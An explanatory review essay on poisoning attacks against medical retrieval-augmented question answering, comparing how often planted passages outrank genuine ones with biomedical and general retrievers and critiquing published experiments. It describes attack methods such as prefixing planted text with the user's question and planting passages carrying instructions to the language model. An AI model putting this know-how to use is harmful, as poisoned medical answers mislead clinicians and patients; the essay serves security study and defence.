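# Planted false passages in medical question answering: are biomedical retrievers and medical language models more vulnerable than general ones?

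## What are biomedical retrievers and medical language models, and how can a planted passage reach an answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a program fetches passages from a corpus (a stored collection of texts) and a language model then writes the answer with those passages in its input. Developers of medical systems adopted RAG quickly because language models produce fluent falsehoods, and the models' training data stop at a fixed date while clinical guidelines keep changing. A system that searches PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature, before it answers has some protection against both problems.

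It also has a new weakness, because anyone who can get text into the corpus can try to change the answers. A planted passage is a false or misleading text that someone adds to the corpus so that the system will find it and base its answer on it. Many medical systems use parts made for medicine in the search stage, the language model, or both, and it isn't obvious whether those parts make a planted passage more or less dangerous.

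### One question, start to finish

BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, includes the question "Is there any association between the human gut microbiome and depression?" Before anyone asks it, the operator splits the corpus into short passages and runs each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Related texts should get similar embeddings. When a user asks the question, the system embeds it too and compares the result with the stored passage embeddings.

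The comparison is usually an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With toy embeddings of three numbers, a question at (2, 1, 0) scores 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7 against a passage at (3, 1, 0), and only 2 against a passage at (1, 0, 4). The score depends on the embedding's length as well as its direction, so a passage at (6, 2, 0), which points the same way as the first but is twice as long, scores 14. The calculation includes no measure of whether a passage is true.

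The retriever does all this and returns the k passages with the highest scores. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a toolkit, MedRAG, that sets k to 32 by default. Its retriever uses only the question, even when the question is multiple-choice, because a doctor with a real question has no answer options. The language model, or reader, then receives a prompt containing the passages, the question and the options, with instructions to act as a medical expert and reason step by step before choosing an answer.

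Retrieved passages affect accuracy much more on some questions than on others. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with and without retrieval. On questions built from research abstracts, retrieval raised accuracy from 36.0% to 67.4%. On US medical licensing questions, accuracy went from 65.0% to 66.6%, a change not much bigger than the error bars. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the contrast is relevant to attacks. The model answers the licensing questions mostly from prior knowledge (what it learned in training) but relies on the retrieved passages for the research questions, so one would expect a planted passage to do more harm on the research questions.

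### The retrievers

BM25, the oldest method still in wide use, needs no neural network. It looks for the question's words in each passage and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) describe a known limit of BM25 in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, which is that it depends on near-exact matches. A passage about "intestinal bacteria and low mood" could therefore score zero on the question above. Dense retrievers compare embeddings instead of words. Three of them, each with about 110 million parameters, recur in the research on medical RAG.

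MedCPT is the biomedical one. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, trained it on PubMed's own search logs from 2020 to 2022, which yielded 255 million pairs of a query and an article that somebody clicked on after typing it. It has one encoder for queries and another for articles. Training adjusts both so that a clicked pair gets a high inner product. For query $q_i$ with clicked article $d_i$, in a batch with other articles $d_m$, the main part of the loss is

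$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(E(q_i)\cdot E(d_i))}{\sum_m \exp(E(q_i)\cdot E(d_m))}$$

where $E$ stands for the embedding. The loss is small only when the clicked article outscores the rest of the batch. Since the rest of the batch is close to a random sample of PubMed, what MedCPT mostly learns is to tell an article on the right topic from articles on other topics. It gets no practice at telling a correct article from an incorrect one on the same topic.

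MedCPT can also confuse similar names. Jin and colleagues give the example of a search for the gene MAP3K3, for which MedCPT also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. BM25 would keep the two apart. To improve the ranking, they trained a second model, a re-ranker, which processes the query and each top article together. Averaged over five biomedical search tasks, the MedCPT retriever scored 0.443 alone and 0.510 with the re-ranker, compared with 0.454 for BM25. Xiong and colleagues used only the two encoders, without the re-ranker.

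Contriever, from Meta, is the general-purpose counterpart. Izacard and colleagues trained it without any queries or clicks. They treated two random spans from the same document as a matching pair and spans from other documents as mismatches. Half the training batches came from Wikipedia and half from a web crawl. A single encoder handles both questions and passages. Because the two matching spans can overlap, training gives some reward for matching exact words, a little as BM25 does.

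Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained an encoder using citations between scientific papers. Each of the roughly 684,000 training examples consists of a paper, a paper it cites and a paper it doesn't cite. The encoder learns to place the first two closer together than the first and third, measured by straight-line distance rather than inner product. It works from titles and abstracts, and its training includes no questions. Xiong and colleagues attribute SPECTER's weak results in retrieving passages for medical questions to this mismatch between its training and the task.

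These differences limit what any comparison can show. MedCPT and Contriever differ in training signal and number of encoders as well as in subject matter. If one is more vulnerable to planted passages, the difference in subject matter may not be the reason.

### How a medical model is made

Developers usually make a medical language model by taking a general-purpose model, called the base model, and training it further on medical text, on medical questions and instructions, or on both (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *A roadmap for medical large language models*). Their choice of training material makes a real difference to what the model learns.

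Meditron took the first path. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, started from Meta's Llama 2 and continued its pretraining (training to predict the next word) on 48.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Full research papers made up about 87% of the tokens and PubMed abstracts about 12%. Clinical guidelines made up only 0.2%, although they feature prominently in accounts of the model. Roughly 1% was general text, included to preserve what the model had already learned. The 70-billion-parameter version that Xiong and colleagues tested had not been trained to follow instructions, so they had to add a dummy worked example to its prompt. A model without that training may handle retrieved text oddly for reasons unrelated to medicine.

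Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the text-only 27-billion-parameter version had no further pretraining. Instead, its developers had a larger model answer medical questions and trained MedGemma on those answers. The questions included about 183,000 from Indian medical entrance exams, 9,000 from US licensing exams and 200,000 synthetic ones. Several of these sets come from the training portions of question sets that researchers also use for testing, so most experiments test MedGemma on a kind of question it was trained on, while Gemma 3 has had less training on such questions.

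Microsoft made LLaVA-Med, a model that takes images as well as text, by further training the general-purpose LLaVA on biomedical figures and their captions.

### The corpora and the questions

Xiong and colleagues assembled the collections used in most later work on medical RAG. Their PubMed corpus holds 23.9 million abstracts, each kept as one passage, and the passages average 296 tokens. They split 9,330 articles from StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, into about 301,000 passages. Eighteen medical textbooks provide another 126,000 passages. They also tried Wikipedia and a combined corpus of all four.

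Some of these collections are easier for an attacker to add text to than others. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, argue that PubMed is open to planted text because it is publicly accessible. But public access only lets people read PubMed; its records come mostly from publishers, so a false abstract would normally have to get past a journal first, even if a careless one. Wikipedia is easier to plant text in, and a system that uses the combined corpus takes on that risk along with the extra coverage. The safety of a hospital's private copy of any of these depends on the people and programs that can add files to it.

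For questions, the same team put together MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 items from five existing sets.

| Question set | Origin | Questions | Answer options | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | Six biomedical subjects from a general exam benchmark | 1,089 | 4 | 63 |
| MedQA-US | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 4 | 177 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 4 | 26 |
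| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 500 | 3 (yes, no, maybe) | 24 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical literature, 2019–2023 rounds | 618 | 2 (yes, no) | 17 |

MedMCQA accounts for more than half of the total, so a figure pooled over all the questions mostly reflects Indian entrance exams. PubMedQA originally came with the abstract that answers each question, but MIRAGE removes it, so the retriever has to find it. Question lengths vary widely, from one line in BioASQ to a description of a whole patient in a typical licensing question. Xian and colleagues describe PubMedQA's questions as significantly longer than the others, but their own table gives the same 24 tokens as above, against 177 for MedQA-US.

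### What a planted passage has to do

A planted passage must meet two conditions for the attack to succeed. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave them their standard form. The retrieval condition is that the passage must be among the top k retrieved for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the reader model, given the passage, must produce the attacker's answer.

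A planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the language model to the false answer, and these conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but wouldn't make the false answer convincing, while a persuasive false account in unusual wording might never be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote a separate part of the passage for each condition. Their attacker could neither view the corpus nor query the language model. Even when the attacker also couldn't see the retriever, five planted texts per question produced the chosen answer for 97% of targets on a set of general-knowledge questions, in a corpus of about 2.7 million clean texts.

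When the reader gets only five passages, five planted texts can fill the whole list. General-domain attacks have since come to need fewer texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted only one text per question and reached 97% on the same question set with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, compared with 69% for the earlier method under the same limit.

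### Measuring the two conditions

Each condition has its own measure. The retrieval success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the planted passage is among the top k retrieved. If an attacker plants one passage for each of 200 questions, and the passage ranks in the top two for 164 of them, the rate at k = 2 is 82%. A reported rate has to include k, because a passage in fifth place counts as a failure at k = 2 and a success at k = 32. Xian and colleagues use a demanding k = 2 for their main results.

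The misled rate is the share of a reader's initially correct answers that become wrong once false text is added. If a reader answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, and 60 of those answers become wrong when the false passages are added, its misled rate is 60/150, or 40%. The 50 questions it got wrong from the start don't count. A weaker reader that starts with 100 correct answers out of 200 and loses 40 has the same misled rate, but its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for the stronger reader. A raw drop in accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare a medical model with its base model, because the model that starts with more correct answers has more of them to lose.

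The misled rate has its own flaw, because some correct first answers are lucky guesses. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a licensing question and half the time on a yes-or-no question, and a false passage presumably overturns a lucky answer more easily than a known one. If a reader has many lucky answers, its misled rate will be high partly because it lacks knowledge, not only because it is easily misled.

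Zou and colleagues report an attack success rate instead of either of these measures. It is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The rate depends both on whether the planted passage is retrieved and on whether the model adopts its answer, and it excludes all other errors, so it is not directly comparable with a misled rate.

### Why specialisation might help, and why it might hurt

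Medical components could plausibly be less vulnerable than general ones. A language model with more medical knowledge has more information to compare with a false passage, so it may keep the right answer where its base model would change it. A retriever that handles medical language better should give genuine articles higher scores, making it harder for a planted passage to outrank them. Xiong and colleagues found that MedCPT gave the best average accuracy of the four retrievers when the corpus was PubMed, but the margin was small, at 69.4% against 69.2% for BM25 and 68.2% for Contriever. Better matching could also help an attacker, since a good medical retriever should find a passage written to address a medical question.

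There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Medical writing uses a narrow vocabulary, and an encoder trained on little else might place all of it close together, so that a false passage lands near the true ones just by using the right terms. The MAP3K3 example suggests this. But MedCPT was trained to separate PubMed articles from one another, more so than Contriever was, and that training could just as well have spread medical texts apart.

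Xian and colleagues argue that real medical queries follow standard patterns, so an attacker can guess roughly what users will ask when writing a planted passage. If they are right, the weakness comes from the subject matter and would affect a general retriever too.

The last worry is that a medical language model might give extra weight to any text that reads like a research paper or abstract, including a planted one. Meditron's additional training data consisted almost entirely of papers and abstracts, which makes this plausible, but Hernández Cano and colleagues did not test for it.

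## Are retrievers trained on biomedical text easier to poison than general ones?

Only one published experiment seems to have tested the same attack on a biomedical retriever and a general-purpose one. Xian and colleagues (ICML 2025) planted passages against MedCPT, SPECTER and Contriever and counted how often each retriever ranked them near the top. MedCPT did so more often than Contriever, by about ten percentage points on average and by thirty on one set of questions, although Xian and colleagues describe all three retrievers as similarly vulnerable. It is much less clear that MedCPT's biomedical training explains the difference.

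### How the attack worked

For each question, Xian and colleagues made a planted passage by copying the question and adding other text after it. They put the passage into the corpus, searched with the question, and counted the attack as a success if the passage ranked first or second. Because the passage begins with the question, its embedding usually stays close to the question's, whatever the added text is about.

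They ran this with three retrievers, three corpora (medical textbooks, StatPearls and PubMed), the five question sets in MIRAGE and five kinds of added text, which makes 225 combinations. To save computing, they used a random 2 million of PubMed's 23.9 million abstracts. The added texts were invented personal details, invented diagnostic information, and passages that the PoisonedRAG method had produced for each of three general-knowledge question sets. Each reported figure is an average over three texts of the same kind, with a standard deviation below 0.07.

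Much of the added text had nothing to do with medicine, such as a student's email address and phone number or a passage about a Dutch national holiday. Even the diagnostic text wasn't closely related to the question placed before it. No language model read the passages in this comparison, so it measures only ranking and can't show whether false text would change a model's answer. Someone who wanted to change a medical answer would add text on the same subject as the question. That text would probably rank at least as high, but the experiment doesn't test this.

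The attacker also has to know the question in advance. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this assumption unrealistic because attackers usually can't see future questions, and they say that attacks that rely on it get much weaker when it fails. This is a fair objection to the size of the success rates, but it matters less for the comparison between retrievers, since the attacker has the same knowledge in each case.

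### The gap between MedCPT and Contriever

Xian and colleagues report all 225 results but no averages. Averaging the 75 results for each retriever gives a retrieval success rate of 0.87 for MedCPT, 0.89 for SPECTER and 0.77 for Contriever. The averages for each retriever on each question set, which cover 15 results each, are more uneven.

| Question set | Average question length in tokens | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
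|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-US | 177 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BioASQ | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All five, equally weighted | | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

BioASQ accounts for more of the gap than any other question set. A planted passage reached the top two results for about 90% of BioASQ questions with MedCPT and about 60% with Contriever. This difference is far larger than the reported standard deviations and appears in all three corpora. MedCPT also did worse on PubMedQA, by 15 percentage points, and on MedMCQA, by 11. On the long licensing questions in MedQA-US, nearly every planted passage succeeded with every retriever, so that set can't show which is easier to poison. MedCPT did slightly better on MMLU-Med.

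The overall order stays the same when each question counts equally, instead of each question set, with rates of 0.82 for MedCPT, 0.86 for SPECTER and 0.73 for Contriever. It also stays the same when the off-topic text is excluded, leaving only the invented diagnostic text (0.87, 0.92 and 0.76, respectively). Xian and colleagues also report a stricter measure, how often the planted passage came first, and those results average 0.86, 0.88 and 0.76.

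The first-place rates are so close to the top-two rates that when a planted passage missed first place, it almost always missed second too. The results don't show how much lower these passages ranked, which matters for systems that give the reader more than two passages. MedRAG gives it 32 by default. With that setting, the gap would disappear if most of the planted passages that missed the top two with Contriever ranked around fifth, but it would remain if they ranked around two-hundredth.

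SPECTER doesn't fit a simple contrast between medical and general retrievers, because it was trained on science in general and had the highest average rate. Its rate also varied the most with the kind of text added. For MMLU-Med questions searched against StatPearls, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 across the five kinds. Xian and colleagues conclude that the kind of text makes little difference, which is roughly true of Contriever but much less true of SPECTER.

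### Weaknesses in the evidence

The 225 combinations are not fully independent evidence. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 pairs of StatPearls and PubMed results match to two decimal places. The two corpora differ greatly in size and content, so planted passages should face different competition from the genuine passages in each. For SPECTER, only 5 of 25 pairs match. Copying one block of the table into another wouldn't fully explain the matches, because only 19 of the 50 pairs match in the first-place results for MedCPT and Contriever. Xian and colleagues don't comment on the matches.

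Whatever the cause, it is safer to treat these as results from two corpora than from three. Without PubMed, MedCPT still has a higher average than Contriever, at 0.88 compared with 0.77. MedCPT's small advantage on MMLU-Med is less reliable because it comes entirely from the two matching blocks. With the textbooks as the corpus, both retrievers have a rate of 0.82 on that set.

The PubMed sample may also have made the attacks succeed more often than they would with the full index. Each PubMedQA question comes from a particular abstract, and the sample should include only about one in twelve of those abstracts, so the best genuine match for most questions was missing. Most of the PubMed articles behind the BioASQ questions would have been missing too. Planted passages therefore had fewer strong competitors. Adding the missing abstracts could lower the success rates by different amounts for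 the two retrievers. It might help MedCPT more, because MedCPT was trained to find the article a PubMed user wants.

Question length can't explain the high success rates on PubMedQA, because its questions are among the shortest. Xian and colleagues attribute the rates to length, arguing that added text changes the meaning of a passage less when the copied question is long. This is reasonable in general, since their examples of added text are 20 to 30 words long, which is a small addition to a 177-token description of a patient but more than doubles the length of a typical BioASQ question.

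Question length explains the results for Contriever better than those for MedCPT. The attack's success rate against Contriever falls as questions get shorter, except on PubMedQA. Against MedCPT, the rates are 0.94 and 0.90 on the two sets with the shortest questions, and only 0.76 on MMLU-Med, where the questions are around three times as long. The questions in those two sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, are about research findings. They look more like PubMed searches than exam questions do, and MedCPT was trained on PubMed searches. It may have become very good at matching this kind of question to any text that contains it. Biomedical training would then be a cause of the weakness, but only for some questions, and nobody has tested this directly.

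### When the attacker has only a paraphrase

A user is unlikely to type the exact words an attacker predicted. Xian and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rephrase the questions so that they no longer matched the planted passage word for word. They did this for three of the five question sets, using only the textbooks as the corpus. The table compares the averages for exact and rephrased questions.

| Question set | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
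|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 0.82 → 0.65 | 0.86 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.70 |
| MedQA-US | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| PubMedQA | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.97 |
| All three | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.88 → 0.86 |

The three retrievers perform almost equally on rephrased questions, but this is weak evidence that they are similarly vulnerable. The test leaves out BioASQ and MedMCQA, where MedCPT did worse than Contriever by 33 and 16 points on the same textbooks. On the two exam sets it does include, MedCPT and Contriever were about level before the rephrasing, and they stayed level because each lost nine or ten points.

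The whole change in their relative position comes from PubMedQA, where Contriever's rate rose from 0.82 to 0.97. This is strange, because rephrasing a question should make it harder to match with a passage that contains the original wording, as it did for MedCPT and SPECTER. GPT-4 may have produced longer questions that somehow suited Contriever, or one of the tables may contain an error. Either way, this one row is weak evidence that the gap disappears.

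Specialised models may react more strongly to rewording than general ones. In *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*, Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024) asked embedding models to match reworded clinical descriptions with the originals. General models did better than clinical ones, which the team attributes to the clinical models having seen too little varied text. This sensitivity hurts ordinary searches, but it could modestly protect against a planted passage that copies a question, because a user's different wording would move the search further from the passage. The exam-question results above show no such advantage for MedCPT over Contriever.

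Attackers may not even need a full paraphrase. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measured how much of a question an attacker has to guess. Sung, Zhou and colleagues used SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents with test claims, such as one about cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. For each claim, they planted five passages containing only some of its words, followed by an unrelated instruction to the language model. Their retriever combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older statistical method that compares patterns of word use.

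On the 162 longer claims, two words chosen at random from the claim got a planted passage into the top ten 39.5% of the time. Four words, about 40% of the usable words in a typical claim, raised this to 89.5%. The test allowed five planted passages and counted any place in the top ten, so these rates are not comparable with Xian and colleagues'. They do suggest that an attacker can succeed with a poor guess at the user's wording.

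### Is Contriever a fair example of a general retriever?

Xian and colleagues compared MedCPT with only one general-purpose retriever, Contriever, so anything unusual about Contriever affects the answer. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of attacks on embedding-based search, reports that Contriever is unusually susceptible to planted passages and doesn't represent other models well. If this also holds for copied questions, a typical general retriever would resist poisoning better than Contriever, and MedCPT would compare even worse than the averages above suggest.

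The results of a later experiment partly agree. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) started with a meaningless 256-character string and changed one character at a time, keeping each change that brought the string's embedding closer to a question's. The string could not contain any of the question's words. After 50,000 attempted changes, Gupta checked whether the string scored higher than the best genuine passage.

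One of Gupta's seven collections was NFCorpus, which contains 3,633 medical documents. There the string won for 99.0% of questions with Contriever, the highest rate among the five retrievers, all of which are general-purpose. The other four had rates between 92.6% and 97.1%. Across all seven collections, Contriever averaged about 85%, second to E5 at about 96%, while the other three averaged between 73% and 77%. Contriever was therefore more vulnerable than most of the five, but not an extreme case.

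These results also show that general retrievers can fail badly on medical questions. NFCorpus was the easiest collection to attack for Contriever, and the easiest or second easiest for three of the other retrievers. But it is also the smallest of the seven collections, so its size rather than its medical content may explain this.

The number of encoders a retriever has could also affect how easy it is to poison. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) found that Contriever retrieved more planted documents than DPR, another general-purpose retriever. One suggested reason is that DPR has separate encoders for questions and documents, so an attacker who adjusts a passage using only the document encoder has less control over how well it matches the question.

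MedCPT also has two encoders, so on this reasoning it should have been harder to attack than Contriever. That protection wouldn't apply to copying the question, which doesn't involve adjusting anything against an encoder. Still, an exact copy of the question gets the same embedding as the question with Contriever's single encoder, which generally isn't the case with MedCPT. Since the difference in design should, if anything, have favoured MedCPT, it is a poor explanation for the higher success rates of attacks on MedCPT. MedCPT's training is a more likely explanation.

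However, a ranking of retrievers under one attack may not hold under another. In Gupta's test, BGE-base, a widely used general retriever, was harder to fool than Contriever. Sung and colleagues attacked its smaller relative, BGE-small, with copied questions and succeeded almost every time. On NFCorpus, at least one of five planted passages reached the top ten for 100% of questions when the passages contained only the question, and for 98.8% when they also contained an unrelated instruction. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also reports large differences between retrievers, and between datasets for the same retriever, in a test where the attacker has full access to the model. General retrievers vary so much that comparing one biomedical model with one general model can't show which class is easier to poison.

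### BM25 and newer biomedical retrievers

BM25 has no embeddings for an attacker to exploit, and it almost completely resisted Gupta's strings, which contained no words from the question. But a medical system that uses BM25 may still be vulnerable to passages that copy the question, because they contain every word that BM25 matches. Sung and colleagues tested BM25 on NFCorpus with the same five planted passages per question.

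| Retriever | Ordinary ranking quality on NFCorpus (0 to 1) | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 0.221 | 82.4% |
| BM25 | 0.308 | 87.6% |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 0.267 | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 0.345 | 98.8% |

The quality score measures how well a retriever ranks relevant documents in its top ten when nobody has tampered with the corpus. BGE-small had the best score and was also the easiest to attack, which fits the worry that better matching helps an attacker too. But the combined retriever was easier to attack than BM25 even though it ranked genuine documents less well. On SciFact, all four methods let a planted passage into the top ten every time. There is no equivalent figure for MedCPT, so a hospital can't use these results to judge whether switching from MedCPT to BM25 would help.

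MedCPT dates from 2023, and newer evaluations suggest it may no longer represent biomedical retrieval well. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) compares retrievers on clinical questions outside standard guidelines, using the same kind of quality score from 0 to 100. MedCPT scored 34.8, below Contriever at 48.5 and BM25 at 67.3. The results list only the name of MedCPT's query encoder, so the test may not have used its article encoder, and leaving that out would put MedCPT at a disadvantage.

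*Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) instead measures answer accuracy, with the same language model reading the passages each time. Across three sets of medical questions and three search methods, accuracy averaged 47.0% with MedCPT, compared with 55.3% with BM25, 51.7% with BGE-large and 50.7% with E5-large.

A planted passage has to outrank genuine ones, which is easier when the retriever scores genuine passages poorly. Attacks on MedCPT might therefore succeed so often partly because it is a weak retriever, a problem that a better biomedical retriever wouldn't share. But on PubMed, Xiong and colleagues found MedCPT slightly better than Contriever, and Xian and colleagues still found it easier to attack.

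Newer biomedical models would allow a fairer comparison. MedEmbed, a family of embedding models for medical text, comes in the same three sizes as BGE, a general family, so the two could be tested at equal size. On ordinary retrieval in *When Cases Get Rare*, MedEmbed scored 52.8, 61.5 and 65.1 from the smallest model to the largest, and BGE scored 58.9, 67.1 and 75.9. Each MedEmbed model did much better than MedCPT but worse than the BGE model of the same size.

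No published study appears to have tested poisoning on MedEmbed or on BMRetriever, another recent biomedical model. The later poisoning experiments on medical collections, including those by Gupta and by Sung and colleagues, used only general retrievers, as did Yang and colleagues' work on medical images. So far, the evidence that biomedical retrievers are easier to poison comes only from MedCPT, and mostly from how it handles short questions.

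## Why does a planted passage rank so high, and does a narrow medical vocabulary help it?

According to Xian and colleagues, a planted passage that opens with a copy of the question ranks high for two reasons. The text after the copy usually changes the passage's score very little, and genuine passages score well below a copy of the question, so the planted passage can lose some of its score and still outrank them. This explains fairly well why the attack works, but not why MedCPT was easier to poison than Contriever. Taken at face value, the measurements suggest that Contriever should have been easier to poison.

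### What added text does to an embedding

Write $f(q)$ for the embedding of a question $q$, and $f(q+p)$ for the embedding of the same question with some text $p$ added after it. Suppose $f(p)$ and $f(q)$ are close to orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so that their inner product is near zero. Xian and colleagues observed that in this case

$$f(q+p) \approx f(q) + v, \quad \text{with } f(q)\cdot v \approx 0.$$

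They call this property orthogonal augmentation. The added text shifts the embedding by $v$, and the shift is nearly at right angles to the question. When someone asks the question, the planted passage therefore scores

$$f(q)\cdot f(q+p) \approx f(q)\cdot f(q) + f(q)\cdot v \approx f(q)\cdot f(q),$$

which is about what an exact copy of the question would score. With toy embeddings, a question at (2, 1, 0) scores 5 against a copy of itself. If the added text moves the copy to (2, 1, 3), the embedding has changed a great deal, but the score is still 5, because the question has a zero in the third place.

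To check the property, the team added three groups of other texts to texts from MedQA-US. The groups varied in length and in similarity to the originals. With Contriever, a MedQA text scored 2.95 against itself on average. The least similar group scored 0.43 against it, and adding those texts changed the score by 0.05, to about 3.00. MedCPT's scores run on a larger scale. With it, a MedQA text scored 88.8 against itself, the least similar group scored 62.5, and adding those texts changed the score by 0.42. The largest average change for either retriever was under 5%.

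The signs in the preprint's table are inconsistent. The average angle between the shift and the question ranges from 92.5° to 99.1° across the six cases. An angle above 90° means a negative inner product, but all six inner products are positive. A few extreme pairs could make the averages disagree like this, but the reported spreads make that unlikely. The table probably lists the inner products without their signs. This doesn't weaken the main argument, because a planted passage that scores 2.90 instead of 3.00 still ranks high.

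The definition requires the added text to be nearly orthogonal to the question. With MedCPT, even the least similar additions scored 62.5, about 70% of the question's score against itself, which isn't close to orthogonal. The shift was still close to a right angle, so the property seems to hold more widely than its definition requires, and the near-orthogonality of the added text can't be why it holds for MedCPT.

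### How close genuine passages come to the question

A planted passage only has to score higher than the genuine passages, so it can lose some of the copy's score. Xian and colleagues measured how close genuine passages come to their questions, using the five highest-ranked textbook passages for each one. The table gives the average angle between question and passage. It also gives the passage's score as a share of the question's score against itself, which is calculated from Xian and colleagues' averages.

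| Question set | Contriever: angle | Contriever: share | MedCPT: angle | MedCPT: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 71° | 28% | 48° | 53% |
| MedQA-US | 72° | 15% | 41° | 69% |
| MedMCQA | 71° | 25% | 53° | 46% |
| PubMedQA | 69° | 28% | 52° | 45% |
| BioASQ | 72° | 23% | 49° | 52% |

(The preprint labels two columns MedQA. The second is presumably PubMedQA, the only set otherwise missing.)

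With Contriever, a BioASQ question scores 4.4 against itself and 1.02 against a typical top-five passage. A planted passage could therefore score roughly three-quarters lower than an exact copy of the question and still compete for first place. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested a different attack on 11 general and biomedical collections and found a related pattern. Planted text tended to fail when the genuine documents were already very similar to the question. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), a study of documents that retrievers wrongly miss, attributes both those misses and successful poisoning to the way rank depends on the geometry of the embeddings and not on relevance alone.

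This reasoning doesn't fit the results for MedCPT. With MedCPT, genuine passages reach 45% to 69% of the question's score against itself, so a planted passage has to keep far more of that score than it does with Contriever. By this reasoning, MedCPT should be harder to attack. But on these same textbooks, planted passages reached the top two for 95% of BioASQ questions with MedCPT and only 62% with Contriever. The reasoning also doesn't explain the results for MedCPT alone, because almost every planted passage succeeded on MedQA-US, where genuine passages come closest to the question's score.

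### Why MedCPT may not be harder to poison

Part of the answer may be that the shares in the table make MedCPT's genuine passages look closer than they are. If medical texts all have something in common, an encoder may place them all in one region, and then even an unrelated medical passage will be at a modest angle to the question. This need not affect the ranking. Suppose the encoder adds the same list of numbers $c$ to every passage embedding $f(d)$. The score becomes

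$$f(q)\cdot (f(d) + c) = f(q)\cdot f(d) + f(q)\cdot c,$$

and the last term is the same for every passage. Take the toy question at (2, 1, 0) and passages at (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 4), which score 7 and 2. Adding (10, 5, 0) to both passages shrinks their angles to the question from 8° and 77° to 2° and 18°. The scores rise to 32 and 27, so the gap is still 5 and the order is the same.

This tight clustering therefore neither helps nor hurts a planted passage when the retriever ranks by inner product, as MedCPT does. The ranking depends on the differences that remain after removing the shared part, and MedCPT's genuine passages may not stand out much there. They averaged 63.7 on MedQA-US, barely more than the 62.5 of the least similar additions in the other test, while a copy of the question scored about 90. Contriever separated the two groups much more clearly, with genuine passages at 1.72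 and the least similar additions at 0.43.

This would resolve most of the puzzle, but the evidence for it is weak. Xian and colleagues don't describe the least similar texts, so 62.5 may not be MedCPT's typical score for unrelated passages. Their Contriever results are also inconsistent, with a MedQA text's average score against itself being 2.95 in one table and 11.6 in another. The MedCPT figures, 88.8 and 92.6, are fairly close.

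With Contriever, planted passages missed the top two for 38% of BioASQ's short questions. If orthogonal augmentation had held, they would have scored near 4.4 and almost never lost to genuine passages, which scored around 1. The property must have broken down for those questions, with the added text removing most of the score that came from the copied question. The check on MedQA texts did not reveal this, and the preprint reports no similar check on short questions.

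The way each model turns many tokens into one embedding could explain the breakdown. Contriever averages the output vectors of the tokens. MedCPT uses only the output at a special marker before the text, and training determines how much each later word influences that output. Under plain averaging, a 17-token BioASQ question followed by 34 tokens of other text would supply only a third of the embedding, while a 177-token licensing question followed by the same amount would supply 84%. If the added text contributed nothing to the score, the BioASQ passage would score about 1.5, only a little above the better genuine passages, so failures would be fairly common.

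Plain averaging is too simple a model, though. For two perpendicular embeddings of equal length, it would produce a shift at 135° to the question's embedding, but the mean measured angles never exceeded 99.1°. In a real encoder, each token's output also depends on the tokens around it. Averaging may still be part of the reason Contriever did better on short questions, but nobody varied averaging on its own in these experiments.

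MedCPT has separate encoders for queries and articles, which further complicates the comparison. If a copied question in the corpus goes through the article encoder, as it should, its score is no longer $f(q)\cdot f(q)$, and the MedCPT shares in the table above are measured against the wrong score. Xian and colleagues write a single $f$ for both questions and passages and don't specify which encoder they used. If they put everything through the query encoder, a copied question would get the same embedding as the user's question, and MedCPT would look easier to poison than it is in normal use.

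The article encoder also takes a title and an abstract as separate inputs, and the preprint doesn't explain how the planted passages were divided between them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, compared embeddings of the same passages with and without their titles. For longer passages, the cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.43 to 0.68, where 1 would mean no change in direction. That test didn't involve MedCPT, but it shows that input format alone can change a passage's embedding substantially.

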